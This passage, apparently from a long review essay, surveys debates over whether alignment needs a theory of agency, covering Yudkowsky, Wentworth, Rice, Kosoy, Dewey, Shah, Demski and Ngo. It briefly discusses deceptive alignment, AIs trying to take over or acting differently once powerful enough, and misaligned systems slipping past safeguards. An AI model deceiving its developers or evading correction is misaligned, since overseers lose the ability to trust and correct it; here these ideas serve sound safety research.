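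Yudkowsky accepts that developers can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but claims that some problems won't show up in them. For example, deceptive alignment requires a system capable enough to see the point of deceiving its developers. He guesses that this problem appears about midway through the alignment problems of superintelligence, in which case around half of them will first appear after it does. That estimate is no more reliable than his guess.

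Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky says that for this to be enough, they would have to predict all the dangerous problems, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still work in a much more capable system, which he thinks sounds hard. But researchers can already study one likely ingredient of deception, the ability to recognise a test.

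The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). He places the critical try at the first point, if there is one, at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He notes that developers can still learn from lesser failures, for example by catching an AI trying to take over. He adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the Moon landing, by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to teach them what they need. *Aligning AGI on the first critical try is plausible* makes a similar point about bridges, which engineers don't have to build a hundred times over.

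These examples also support the other side, because the engineers had a theory of how a test differs from the real thing. A bridge ten times as long, wide and thick as a model weighs a thousand times as much, but its supports have only a hundred times the cross-section, so each square centimetre carries ten times the load. Engineers can learn from a small model if they know this, but otherwise they may conclude from it that a fatal design is safe. Nobody has a comparable rule for what happens to an AI system's alignment as the system becomes more capable.

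The argument from the first critical try is a good reason to want some understanding that carries over from safe systems to dangerous ones, but it doesn't show that this has to be a theory of agency. A detailed understanding of how neural networks work might be enough. A theory of agency also has the same problem it is meant to solve, because nobody can check it against a dangerous AGI beforehand.

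Some critics doubt that there will be one decisive attempt. They expect developers to align many general systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, before any of them could overpower humanity. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and correcting misalignment in early AGI systems even if nobody can solve alignment first. Yudkowsky's argument counts against this plan only if a misaligned system could get past the safeguards or become too powerful to correct before anyone noticed. One commenter on *The rocket alignment problem part 2*, a discussion of a failed SpaceX launch, also complained that such launches are poor evidence for Yudkowsky's argument, because a company's choice to learn from failures doesn't show that anything needed to be perfect the first time.

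### Wentworth on proxies

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, gives a more abstract argument in *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022). He begins with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded it for the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones, and when they rewarded it for total weight, it made a few great lumps of steel. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks what people want stops tracking it when somebody optimises for the measure.

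An obvious way to align an AI is to have people label its actions as good or bad and train it to do more of the good ones. The labels, however, record only what looks good to people. In everyday life, what looks good is usually close enough to what is good, but Wentworth thinks a powerful system trained this way would create a world that only looks wonderful. Even with perfect labels, developers would still face the problem of inner alignment.

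How badly a proxy fails depends on how it differs from the goal. Suppose that a score *M* is the sum of true quality *G* and random error, that the two are independent, and that both follow bell curves of the same width around zero. Then

$$E[G \mid M = m] = \frac{m}{2}$$

Candidates that score 4 have an average true quality of only 2, but someone who searches harder for a high score still gets higher quality. Wentworth's argument depends on the more serious failure in the nail factory, where the search for a high score led to objects whose scores no longer had much to do with their usefulness.

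Many people conclude that every measure must eventually fail. Wentworth disagrees, and gives an example from electronics. An engineer worries that a device leaks secret signals by radio, and makes sure that the leaked signal has zero correlation with the secret one. An eavesdropper may still learn something. For example, let the secret signal *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal *Y* be *X*². The correlation is zero, because correlation detects only a tendency for one quantity to rise or fall in a straight line with the other. But whenever *Y* is 0, the eavesdropper knows that *X* is 0. The engineer should have used mutual information, which measures everything that one signal reveals about the other:

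$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

In this example it is about 0.92 bits. If the engineer reduces it to zero, the eavesdropper can learn nothing about the secret from the radio signal, however clever they are. Wentworth calls a definition that holds up in this way a "True Name". He wants True Names for concepts such as "optimiser" and "goal", which would let researchers inspect a trained system for a goal that nobody intended. He also wants one for human values, or for something that reliably points to them.

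Wentworth acknowledges that people can succeed without a True Name. Competition and reputation led manufacturers to make good nails long before anyone had a robust mathematical theory of markets. People could also see that the one-time pad, a cipher that uses a fresh random key as long as the message, was secure before anyone could prove it. But he answers that people also repeatedly got markets and ciphers wrong, often disastrously, and that without the True Name they might not discover their mistakes until too late.

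It is less clear that the concepts he wants have True Names. Human values may not have a neat definition like the one found for secrecy. Researchers who share his hopes have also made limited progress. According to *Deconfusion*, a page from the research group Dovetail, people in agent foundations have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable, but haven't managed to define them because they are still very confused. One commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* thought a plan should have achievable tolerances, just as engineers allow for a realistic amount of hardware failure, and shouldn't depend on perfect mathematical knowledge.

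The radio example also includes an opponent from the start. If developers could build a system that was roughly on their side and helped them correct its mistakes, it might never search for gaps in their definitions. A definition also protects only what it covers. Even if the radio signal has zero mutual information with the secret, someone could still learn the secret by measuring the device's electricity use.

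### What is the theory supposed to be for?

Soares wants clearer concepts, Beth wants something like mechanics, and Wentworth wants definitions that survive any amount of pressure. These are different products. In 2020, Issa Rice sorted the public arguments for HRAD according to what the work is meant to deliver, and Rice and Manheim later added a fourth case:

- **General clarity.** People who are less confused about agency will be better at predicting, avoiding and fixing safety problems. They don't need an exact theory for this, or even a final one.
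- **A theory to build from.** An exact theory of rationality would let people construct at least one AGI from the ground up and understand how it reasons.
- **A theory that predicts any agent.** People could apply it to whatever system somebody had built, including a neural network that nobody understands, and work out roughly what the system will do.
- **Incidental utility.** This is the weak claim, which Wei Dai made for decision theory, that the work is worth doing.

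The difference between building and predicting is one of logic. Let *P*(*x*) mean that people can understand and predict AI system *x* well enough to be satisfied with it. Then the two aims are

$$\text{building: } \exists x\, P(x) \qquad\qquad \text{predicting: } \forall x\, P(x)$$

Prediction is a more demanding aim than building because it requires people to understand every system, while builders need only one that they understand. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, but Wentworth says he is mainly working towards it and expects the problem to be solvable. He has since explained that he means prediction as in statistical mechanics, the theory that relates heat and pressure to the motion of particles. In principle one could calculate everything from the laws governing the particles, but in practice nobody could predict much of interest that way.

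Most statements Rice collected from people at MIRI support general clarity. Demski, for example, wrote that he doesn't believe there is "a true rationality out there in the world", but that safety work seems fairly hopeless while people are so confused about what they use words like "agency" to describe. But he also expects people will eventually be able to build agents from the ground up. Rob Bensinger thought both aims sounded about right, because using mathematics to understand reasoning would probably improve people's informal descriptions of it too. He added that it is hard for people to say what becoming less confused will look like while they are still confused.

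Daniel Dewey, then a program officer at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2017 that the axiomatic descriptions HRAD might produce could require too much computation for any practical system. He noted that AIXI, for instance, didn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. This is a serious objection to building an AGI from the theory, but not to using the theory to help AGI developers think more clearly. Developers can learn from it without running it on a computer, just as people can learn from AIXI without building it.

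Rice put the whole case for giving HRAD priority into a logical formula, which with shorter labels is

$$U \land \big(C \lor (E \land H) \lor A\big)$$

Here *U* means that safety research on machine learning is unpromising, *C* that even an inexact theory of rationality would help to align AGI, *E* that an exact theory exists to be found, *H* that people could use it to help align AGI, and *A* that someone can find a theory that predicts arbitrary agents. Dewey disputes *H*, but even if *H* is false, the formula can still be true because of *C* or *A*. To refute the formula, a critic has to reject all three alternatives inside the brackets or show that research on machine learning is promising enough to make *U* false. Doing so would still not refute the claim of incidental utility.

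Dai's worry that such research might advance AI capabilities does apply to all four cases. MIRI took it seriously in 2018 and described two possibilities. Deconfusion might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds to guarantee that rounding errors stay within known limits, but doesn't make computers faster. Or it might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. MIRI thought it very difficult to tell in advance which one a given insight would resemble.

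### Kosoy's three plans

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, preferred to classify the aims by how strong a safety guarantee each would provide. In a comment on Rice's post, she described three plans, from the strongest and hardest to the weakest and easiest.

Plan A requires a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm satisfies the definition. If nobody can find a proof, a solid base of theory and experiment would do, "similarly to the situation in cryptography". Kosoy makes this comparison only in passing, but it helps explain what she is asking for. Cryptographers use complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, to prove that anyone who can break a particular cipher quickly can also solve some other problem quickly. In 1979, Michael Rabin published an encryption scheme and proved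 that recovering messages from it is as hard as factoring a certain large number. Nobody has proved that factoring the number is hard, but people rely on its difficulty because mathematicians have long searched for a fast method on ordinary computers without success.

An alignment proof of this kind would show that the algorithm could fail only if some clearly stated and well-tested assumption were false. But alignment researchers have no equivalent of cryptographers' agreed definitions of what it means to break a cipher, and they would have to find one before they could prove anything.

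Plan B also starts with a definition, but calls for two algorithms: one that is provably aligned but too slow to use, and a practical one that informal arguments and experiments suggest is as well aligned as the first. Kosoy's model for this is Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of how good each action is in each situation. Mathematicians have proved that its estimates become correct under suitable conditions, but the table is far too large for most real problems. Deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, is practical, but Kosoy knew of no comparable guarantee for it.

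Plan C is to develop rigorous models of every way in which alignment could fail, then argue informally that a particular algorithm avoids them. Kosoy compares this to the theory of overfitting, in which a system fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. One concept in that theory is VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a sheet of paper, it is 3. A family with a very high VC dimension can fit almost any training data, so a good fit is poor evidence that it has learned anything. Kosoy says that concepts like this make people's reasoning more precise even when they can't calculate the numbers for a real system. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, supports work on learning theory for a similar reason. It hopes this work will provide warning signs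 of failure and proofs that certain approaches can't work.

Kosoy thinks that a sane civilisation would not build AGI until it could carry out Plan A. In practice, she would use the best plan available when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. She thinks a theory that predicts any agent's behaviour is too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary computer code is almost always intractable. By Rice's theorem, no program can correctly answer a given question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is always the same. Researchers would therefore need some restrictions on how the agent works.

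Rohin Shah thought HRAD was too far removed from the safety of AGI, but he was more optimistic about these plans because all three directly concern the AI system that people will eventually build. Kosoy replied that her own programme needs some of the same ideas as HRAD. Human values probably belong to agents embedded in the world, and an AI that learns from a person has to translate what that person knows into its own point of view. She thinks this translation requires an account of counterfactuals, the outcomes of actions that nobody took.

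## Why do others think applied safety research can proceed without it?

Daniel Dewey accepted much of the case for HRAD but still thought other safety research deserved more support. In 2017, when he led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, he published an assessment of MIRI's programme. After spending more than 100 hours trying to write down a detailed argument for the programme, he and his colleagues fell back on a simple one. If developers lack a satisfying description of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes in designing it, and even a minor mistake could be catastrophic in a very advanced system.

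Dewey agreed that existing descriptions such as AIXI are unsatisfying, that some plausible mistakes would be catastrophic, and that people would at some point lose the ability to intervene in certain systems. But he doubted that HRAD would provide a satisfying description, and he thought researchers had a better option.

### Dewey's estimates

Dewey estimated the chance that HRAD, if it reached a high level of maturity, would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI becomes possible. He put it at about 20% if researchers had done relatively little other alignment research, and at about 10% given the other research he expected them to do. He thought the lower figure should guide decisions.

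These are one person's rough guesses, and a 10% chance of significantly helping to prevent a catastrophe is worth paying for, as Dewey also thought. He was keener to support some HRAD because few other people were likely to fund it, and he thought MIRI was about the right size at the time. He was more enthusiastic about other safety work partly because it would bring more machine-learning researchers into the field.

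He mainly doubted whether HRAD would apply to real systems. He took its goal to be a set of axioms that completely describe some aspect of good reasoning. He had found no case in which anyone used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in an AI system, or to design a system without the fault. If HRAD were going to help with advanced AI, he would have expected some early results to help with current AI. He also thought a correct description could be of little use to engineers. For example, one might describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, the part of AIXI that makes predictions, but this might not help anyone understand how the network works or how it could fail.

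Kaj Sotala, replying to Dewey, suggested that the axioms don't have to describe the whole system. His example was software in which several processes use the same data. The processes can easily corrupt the data or wait for each other forever, so computer scientists developed temporal logics for stating exactly what they want to happen. For example, they can require that a process which asks for a resource always gets it eventually:

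$$G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{access})$$

Here *G* means "at every time from now on" and *F* means "at some later time". The formula doesn't cover the user interface or how much memory the program needs, but it helps programmers avoid one kind of mistake. Sotala thought HRAD might similarly produce exact requirements for one part of an AI's design. Dewey found the comparison interesting. The comparison works less well for neural networks, because programmers can see which lines of their code request a resource, but nobody can yet find the parts of a network that correspond to a "belief" or "goal".

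Dewey also gave weight to how few AI researchers strongly advocated HRAD. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisors to review five of MIRI's papers. Based on the reviews, it concluded that this research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, though it called this conclusion "particularly tentative". Dewey cautioned that experts can neglect good work for social reasons. He was fairly sure that MIRI's decision theory was a significant step forward in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up.

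Richard Ngo, who now works in agent foundations, is harsher. In *What just happened* (2026), he says that Dewey let people who didn't yet take the risks of AGI seriously decide what was promising. According to Ngo, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017 and OpenAI $30 million. His criticism may fit the professors, but Dewey relied most on his technical advisors, who he said understood why alignment matters. A commenter made a better complaint in 2017. All four advisors on an earlier MIRI grant either came from machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they may have had the same blind spots.

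### Learning to reason from humans

The research Dewey preferred drew heavily on the ideas of Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had earlier worked on problems like MIRI's. In most machine learning, developers reward a system for its results and let it find its own way to them. Dewey wanted developers to train the system's reasoning to match what people demonstrate or approve of. A very harmful decision could then only result from a series of steps that people had endorsed. The system could also learn to be cautious, and to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or it wasn't confident they would approve.

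Christiano argued that a system needs only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they don't want it to kill them. If its picture of what they want is even roughly right, it will ask them what to do and won't manipulate them, and their answers will improve the picture. He compared the right behaviour to a target in the middle of a massive crater. On this view, developers only have to land somewhere in the crater, whereas Soares thinks a more powerful optimiser needs more precise aim.

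Wei Dai worried that a system trained like this would have trouble competing, because if its overseers disapproved of some powerful but dangerous technique, another developer could build a system that used it. He also thought Christiano's approach might look more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code for some of them, and that many of their difficulties would come up for MIRI too. A logical inductor, for example, can be unreliable in much the same way as a neural network. He thought researchers should concentrate on such shared problems before working on decision theory or self-reference.

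Dewey admitted that his arguments for the approach were "pretty loose". He thought learned rules of reasoning might be much harder to align than rules written by people, and that parts of HRAD might be necessary after all.

Developers later trained language models with human feedback, but this tested only part of Dewey's proposal. Usually, people compare a model's finished answers, and developers reward the model for producing the kind people prefer. This doesn't require anyone to endorse each step of the model's reasoning. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, a later essay in the same series, Ngo says that the engineering work separated from the theoretical arguments for its safety almost immediately. The success of these models as products therefore shows that human feedback is useful, but not that it leads to an AGI whose reasoning people would endorse.

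### MIRI's replies to Dewey

Nate Soares replied that Dewey had summarised MIRI's case fairly well but had misplaced some of the emphasis. Soares didn't expect AGI to need bug-free code or a literal proof of safety. He thought a serious flaw was less likely to cause a disaster than to leave developers with a system that didn't work, or one they could easily see was misaligned but couldn't work out how to fix.

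Soares worried about mistaken choices that look small early on but are very hard to undo. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording the text's length at the start. A careless program can therefore copy a long text into a short space and overwrite whatever comes next, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later. Soares thought that developers without a theory of how AGI reasons would have to make many such choices by guesswork, and that they couldn't easily work out how their system reasons late in the project.

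He also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it mostly combined ideas AI researchers already had. He preferred the examples of Turing, Shannon and Bayes. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their methods, and he hoped they would one day use a good theory of logical uncertainty in a similar way. This reasonably answers Dewey's request for a precedent, but probability theory mostly helps researchers choose and understand methods, and nobody has used it to establish that a large neural network has the goals its developers wanted.

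MIRI's Rob Bensinger thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the alternative could work. He quoted Christiano, who put the odds that his own overall approach could work at "something like 50-50" and described MIRI's answer as "obviously not". Dewey had also suspected that he and MIRI might disagree less about HRAD than about everything else. If so, he could have become somewhat more optimistic about HRAD and still recommended the same grants.

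### Shah's three claims

Rohin Shah made the disagreement more specific in an online exchange with Abram Demski. He listed three things of which MIRI's researchers seemed to him unusually confident:

1. People can learn more than they already know about how ideal agents reason, or perhaps about how any agent does.
2. This will allow them to build AI systems that they understand better than today's systems.
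3. They will learn it in time to affect real AI systems, either because progress is unusually easy or because AGI is a long way off.

Shah agreed that there is more to learn about ideal agents, and he somewhat agreed that learning it would help people build systems they understand better. But he didn't agree that this knowledge would come in time. So he could admire logical induction as mathematics and still advise safety researchers to work on something else. Similarly, he thought a biologist who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them.

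### The argument from levels

Shah's doubts about how much the theory would help come from a general view that people build complicated things in layers, and that someone working on one layer tries not to think about the layers below. In the programming language Python, `x + y` gives the correct sum of two whole numbers, however large. A programmer using C sometimes has to remember how the computer stores them. Eight binary digits can represent the numbers from 0 to 255, so if a program stores 200 + 100 in that space, the result is 44, which is 300 − 256. Programmers call an abstraction "leaky" if they have to keep thinking about the layers below it. But even in C, nobody adding two numbers has to think about the logic gates, the tiny circuits that combine ones and zeros.

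Logic gates behave almost exactly as theory predicts, so engineers could use them to build processors, then write operating systems for the processors, and eventually create search engines. Explaining a search engine only in terms of gates would be hopeless, even though nobody could have built one without them.

According to Shah, people can't build such towers on inexact theories, but they can use those theories to draw conclusions about closely related things. For example, theories about why England had an industrial revolution when it did help people think about industrial revolutions, but nobody has built layers of further theory and engineering on them. Shah thinks people can use an inexact theory to build things "one level above" it, but that building anything two or more levels above it is very hard.

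He counts at least two steps between MIRI's work and the systems it is meant to make safe:

$$\text{MIRI's theory} \rightarrow \text{machine learning} \rightarrow \text{AGI}$$

Issa Rice calls these levels of indirection, since an AGI doesn't consist of machine-learning theory in the way that a processor consists of gates. The problem is similar, though. Suppose theorists show how an ideal reasoner with limited time would treat its own future beliefs. Someone then has to argue that a trained neural network resembles this reasoner closely enough, and that the resemblance will survive in a much more capable successor. If the original theory is only roughly right, the conclusion can become false at each step. Shah held this view "with weak confidence".

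His argument would go too far if it ruled out every inexact idea in AI safety, including those he works with himself, so he exempts conceptual work on machine learning. That work is also inexact, but it is already about the systems people want to make safe, so a single rough layer may be enough. The work on learned optimisation seems to qualify, since someone who understands the red doors example can ask whether a particular network has learned the wrong goal without first relating a theory of ideal agents to neural networks.

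Some people who enjoy agent foundations agree that it is far removed from current AI. One commenter on Ngo's first essay got into the field very early, and a paper on cooperation between programs cites him for its main result. He calls agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but doesn't think it has much to do with aligning the AIs companies are developing now.

Ngo thinks the theory could still become relevant to the AI that people are building. He says that both MIRI and Christiano saw an understanding of intelligence mainly as a way to build aligned AGI from scratch. Companies might instead build AGI out of neural networks without understanding intelligence, and people might then use such an understanding to align it. Shah thinks this two-step route won't work with an inexact theory. It would need either a more exact theory than he expects or some way to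 keep the errors under control.

### Can people build on a theory that is sometimes wrong?

Daniel Filan began by arguing that people already build on very inexact theories. Business schools teach rough theories of management, and he pointed to evidence that management advice makes companies in developing countries more productive. He also said that the founders of the United States designed its government after long discussions about how a state can protect liberty. Shah agreed that the theories were worth developing, and the second example impressed him, if Filan was right about it. But he thought that a company or a constitution is only one level above the theory behind it.

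Filan's other reply was that engineers can build reliable things from unreliable parts, provided they know how unreliable the parts are. Some transistors in a computer can fail without stopping it, because the designers allowed for failures. He agreed with Shah that every extra layer adds requirements that can break. If a system has five layers, each of which works 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, then the chance that everything works is

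$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

But suppose the engineers make three copies of each layer and accept whatever at least two of them agree on. A layer now gives the wrong result only if two or three copies fail:

$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 \approx 0.007$$

This cuts the fault rate of each layer from 5% to about 0.7%, and all five layers work about 96% of the time. (The calculation assumes that the voting mechanism itself never fails.)

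Voting also requires the copies to fail independently. Suppose two percentage points of the original 5% come from a design error that affects all three copies. Voting then reduces the fault rate only to about 2.3%, and the five layers work about 89% of the time. If the whole 5% comes from shared errors, voting does not help. A mistaken theory of agency is more like a design error than a broken transistor, because everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake. Filan's reply therefore works best when people know where the theory is likely to be wrong as well as how often.

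In a comment on Rice's post, David Manheim suggested that Shah had described the advantage of exact theories slightly wrongly. Moving up a level always loses some accuracy, even in physics, but physicists can calculate how much. Economists can't do the same with what psychologists know about human irrationality. They sometimes do better with a model of perfectly rational people, which they know is false, because they have some idea how wrong it is.

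Shah agreed that error bars would help, but he would be surprised if a theory of embedded agents produced narrow enough ones. Theorists have tried to calculate limits on how badly a neural network will do on examples it hasn't seen. As far as he knew, those limits were too loose to be useful, except in special cases unlike the main successes of deep learning. A limit is useless if, for instance, it guarantees only that a network will get fewer than 100% of new examples wrong.

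Filan thought most of the steps between theory and a working system cause no trouble, since programmers can rely on computer hardware and ordinary arithmetic. His main exception was machine learning, which he agreed often lacks good theory. This concedes a lot, because Shah was worried about machine learning in particular. If MIRI hoped to avoid machine learning altogether, Shah wanted to know when MIRI's theory would account for how much computation things require.

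Demski thought that Shah was asking for the wrong kind of exactness. In computer security, people don't usually need an exact model of an attacker. They want an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each of which is very likely to be true. If a system is safe whenever three assumptions hold, and each has a 98% chance of holding, then the chance that it is unsafe is at most

$$2\% + 2\% + 2\% = 6\%$$

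Unlike the calculation for layers, this doesn't require the failures to be independent. It also doesn't require anyone to predict what the system will do, so an incomplete theory could be enough if it led to the right three assumptions.

Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system people actually build. The one-time pad is perfectly secure if its users keep the key secret, choose it at random and never use any of it twice. In the 1940s, the manufacturer of some Soviet pads duplicated pages, and American codebreakers read some of the messages. The theorem was still true, but those pads violated one of its assumptions. People can at least check whether two pages are identical, but it is hard even to say what "the system's goal stays the same" would mean for a neural network, let alone be 98% sure of it. Demski could reply that this is why researchers need clearer concepts,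 but Shah's point is that clearer concepts of an ideal agent won't be enough unless somebody also connects them to the network.

### Choosing what to work on when time is short

Demski was also pessimistic about whether the theory would arrive in time. He worked on it because he was even more pessimistic about aligning AI without it, and because he thought he was better suited to this work than to the alternatives. He and Shah could therefore agree about how slowly theory progresses and still make different choices.

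A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how. Let *a* be the chance that applied research succeeds in making AGI safe, and *t* the chance that a theory of agency arrives in time and does so. If either would be enough and they succeed or fail independently, the chance of a good outcome is

$$1 - (1-a)(1-t)$$

More theory helps only if applied research would have failed, and vice versa. Suppose two people agree that theory has a 2% chance of succeeding and that a new team of theorists would raise this by 0.1 percentage points, but they disagree only about applied research.

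| | Pessimist about current methods | Optimist about current methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that applied research succeeds | 1% | 70% |
| Increase in that chance from a new applied team | 0.02 points | 0.2 points |
| Total benefit of a new applied team | 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 points | 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 0.20 points |
| Total benefit of a new theory team | 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10 points | 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 points |

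The pessimist should fund the theorists, who do about five times as much good as the applied team on the pessimist's assumptions, while the optimist should fund the applied team, which does more than six times as much good as the theorists on the optimist's. Both choices are rational, and a better argument about the nature of agency might not change either one.

The result also depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work. If the optimist came to think that applied research was so crowded that another team would add only 0.02 points to its chance of success, the theorists would be the better choice, because they would add 0.03. This would be true even though the optimist still gives applied research a 70% chance of success and theory only 2%. This was part of Dewey's reason for supporting some HRAD. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, an online discussion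 of his assessment, quotes a similar argument from the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. She thought MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Shah accepted that applied research would look worse if AI suddenly became much more capable and people had to get everything right beforehand, because they couldn't learn as much from experiments. Even then, he wouldn't have been convinced that MIRI's approach was the right one. Dewey gave a similar answer to a commenter who thought that a sudden jump would favour HRAD, saying he feared that trying to solve everything formally in advance would be riskier than building systems that accept correction.

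Shah, who now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, still expects researchers to learn a lot from experience. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he said he wasn't persuaded by the usual arguments that AI is likely to end up misaligned. According to a summary by the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, Shah sees some risk that AIs will behave differently once they are powerful enough to take over. But he thinks researchers can already make repeated attempts at the underlying problems, such as supervising systems more capable than people.

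In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, Shah says his team often plans three months to five years ahead and doesn't try to foresee every problem that will ever arise. A theory that needs twenty years of work would come too late for those plans, but that is partly because of how the team chose to plan. If a problem takes twenty years to solve, people who plan five years ahead will never have a good time to start on it.

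### Can AI speed up the theory?

Recent expectations about AI progress mostly worsen theorists' shortage of time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes exponential improvement in AI capabilities, which may accelerate further as developers use AI to build AI. It also finds that more capable models are better aligned by several measures, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Optimists can take this as a sign that applied methods work, though pessimists can conclude that these methods are falling behind.

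Ngo reports that several safety researchers, including Christiano, take seriously the possibility of an imminent "software-only singularity", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing many more chips. If that happens, researchers may have only a few years left to finish a theory of agency. Ngo doesn't expect it to happen. He also remembers Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, arguing in 2019 that AGI was about six years away, or around 2025. People who gave up long-term research because of a forecast like that may have done so too early.

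AI may also help the theorists. Kearns and Roth (2026), in *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, say that AI tools can now write rigorous proofs from only a researcher's high-level sketch. Both study the theory of machine learning, which is not far from agent foundations. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a February 2026 challenge that gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with their AI models. An AI agent called Aletheia was among the leaders. Its developers also ran it on 700 problems listed as open in a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and report that it resolved four open questions.

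Faster proofs may not help if AGI also arrives sooner. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a theory of agency needs 30 more years of work at the present speed and that AGI is 10 years away. If AI doubles the speed of the theorists but also halves the time until AGI, they get 5 years at double speed, which is still 10 years' worth of work. AI improves the theory's chances only if it speeds up the theory more than it speeds up progress toward AGI. Progress on one is hard to separate from progress on the other. Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that companies are interested in mathematical AI partly because they see mathematical precision as a key to general intelligence.

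AI tools may also be least useful for the hardest part of the work. To solve the five-and-ten problem, researchers need an account of the actions an agent doesn't take, and they can't ask an AI for a proof until they know what to prove. Garrabrant and his colleagues might have finished *Logical Induction* sooner with today's tools, but they would still have needed the idea of judging a reasoner by whether traders can exploit it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, and that this part was always a by-product of mathematicians' work, whose purpose is human understanding. Deconfusion research is unusually dependent on the part he thinks machines don't yet supply. But he is describing AI in 2026, and later systems may be better at finding definitions.

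In 2017, a commenter on Dewey's assessment suggested that people could use applied research to align systems of modest ability, which might then make much more progress on HRAD than MIRI could. If this works, researchers could build capable AI before finishing the theory, as long as they finish it before building AI that is too powerful to correct. AI systems have already started on applied alignment research. Anthropic had AI agents try to reduce ten measurable alignment failures, including deception, and reports that their best method for reducing deception outperformed ideas from experienced researchers.

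The agents in that experiment had a score to improve, but a theorist looking for a definition of "agent" has no such score. People can use a formal proof even if they don't trust the system that wrote it, because a computer can check each step, but no computer can check whether a definition captures what people meant by "goal". People would have to judge that themselves while still confused about the subject, or trust the AI that proposed the definition.

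## Could there be an exact theory of rational agency?

Shah's argument from levels depends on his expectation that any theory of agency will be inexact. Richard Ngo gave reasons to expect this in a 2018 essay, where he called the opposite view "realism about rationality". Ngo has since moved much closer to that view. Several people who work on these questions replied to his essay, and their answers differ more than his two labels suggest.

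### Momentum and fitness

Ngo compared three properties that people use to describe and predict things: momentum in physics, evolutionary fitness in biology, and intelligence in AI. Momentum has an exact equation, which at everyday speeds is mass times velocity, whatever the object is made of. Fitness is roughly how good an organism is at leaving descendants, and no biologist can write it as a simple function of the organism's traits. Thick fur, for example, helps a fox in the Arctic but harms it in the Sahara. Ngo thought no such equation exists, because one would have to describe the whole organism, its genes and its surroundings.

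Realism about rationality is the view that intelligence is more like momentum. Ngo said that this mindset makes the following ideas seem natural:

- A simple but powerful theory describes intelligence in general. (Ngo didn't count AIXI, for the same reason that he didn't count physics as a simple and powerful description of biology.)
- There is an ideal decision theory.
- AGI will very likely be an agent.
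- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some piece of data, are foundational to the study of knowledge.
- Given certain evidence, there is an objectively right degree of confidence in a claim, even for a reasoner with limited computing power.
- Aumann's agreement theorem is relevant to people. (The theorem concerns ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs. If each one's opinion is common knowledge between them, their opinions must be the same.)
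- Morality is quite like mathematics, in that certain kinds of moral reasoning are just correct.
- It makes sense to define what humanity wants by an idealised process of reflection, whose result doesn't depend much on morally arbitrary details.
- Contradictory preferences are really bad, even when there is no clear way for them to lead to bad consequences.

Ngo didn't claim that all of these are false, and some could be true even if others are not. For example, someone could expect AGI to be an agent because companies make money from agents, and have no opinion about ideal decision theory.

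Ngo's main reason for doubt was that the intelligent things we know about, brains and neural networks, are very messy. People's ability to cope with problems that evolution never prepared them for needn't mean that intelligence has a neat general principle. Animals can also thrive in new environments, and nobody concludes from this that fitness has a neat equation. He also thought that scepticism should be the default, because most things can't be formalised.

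The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. A friend told Ngo that accepting a contradiction in one's moral views was like accepting an intuition that 51 is prime (it is 3 × 17). Ngo thought moral views were more like tastes in food. The friend replied that in a much larger and more intelligent mind, such a contradiction would break the thought process. Ngo thought that a much smarter agent could still be a patchwork, and that there might be "no canonical way" to scale up his own mind.

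Vanessa Kosoy thought he had chosen a bad example, because fitness has a perfectly good definition, the expected number of descendants. Daniel Filan similarly described evolution as a mathematical theory with some inputs that are hard to specify. A simple case shows what they meant. Suppose a fraction *p* of a population carries some gene variant, carriers leave *w*₁ offspring on average, and the rest leave *w*₂. If we ignore sex, mutation and luck, the fraction in the next generation is

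$$p' = \frac{p\,w_1}{p\,w_1 + (1-p)\,w_2}$$

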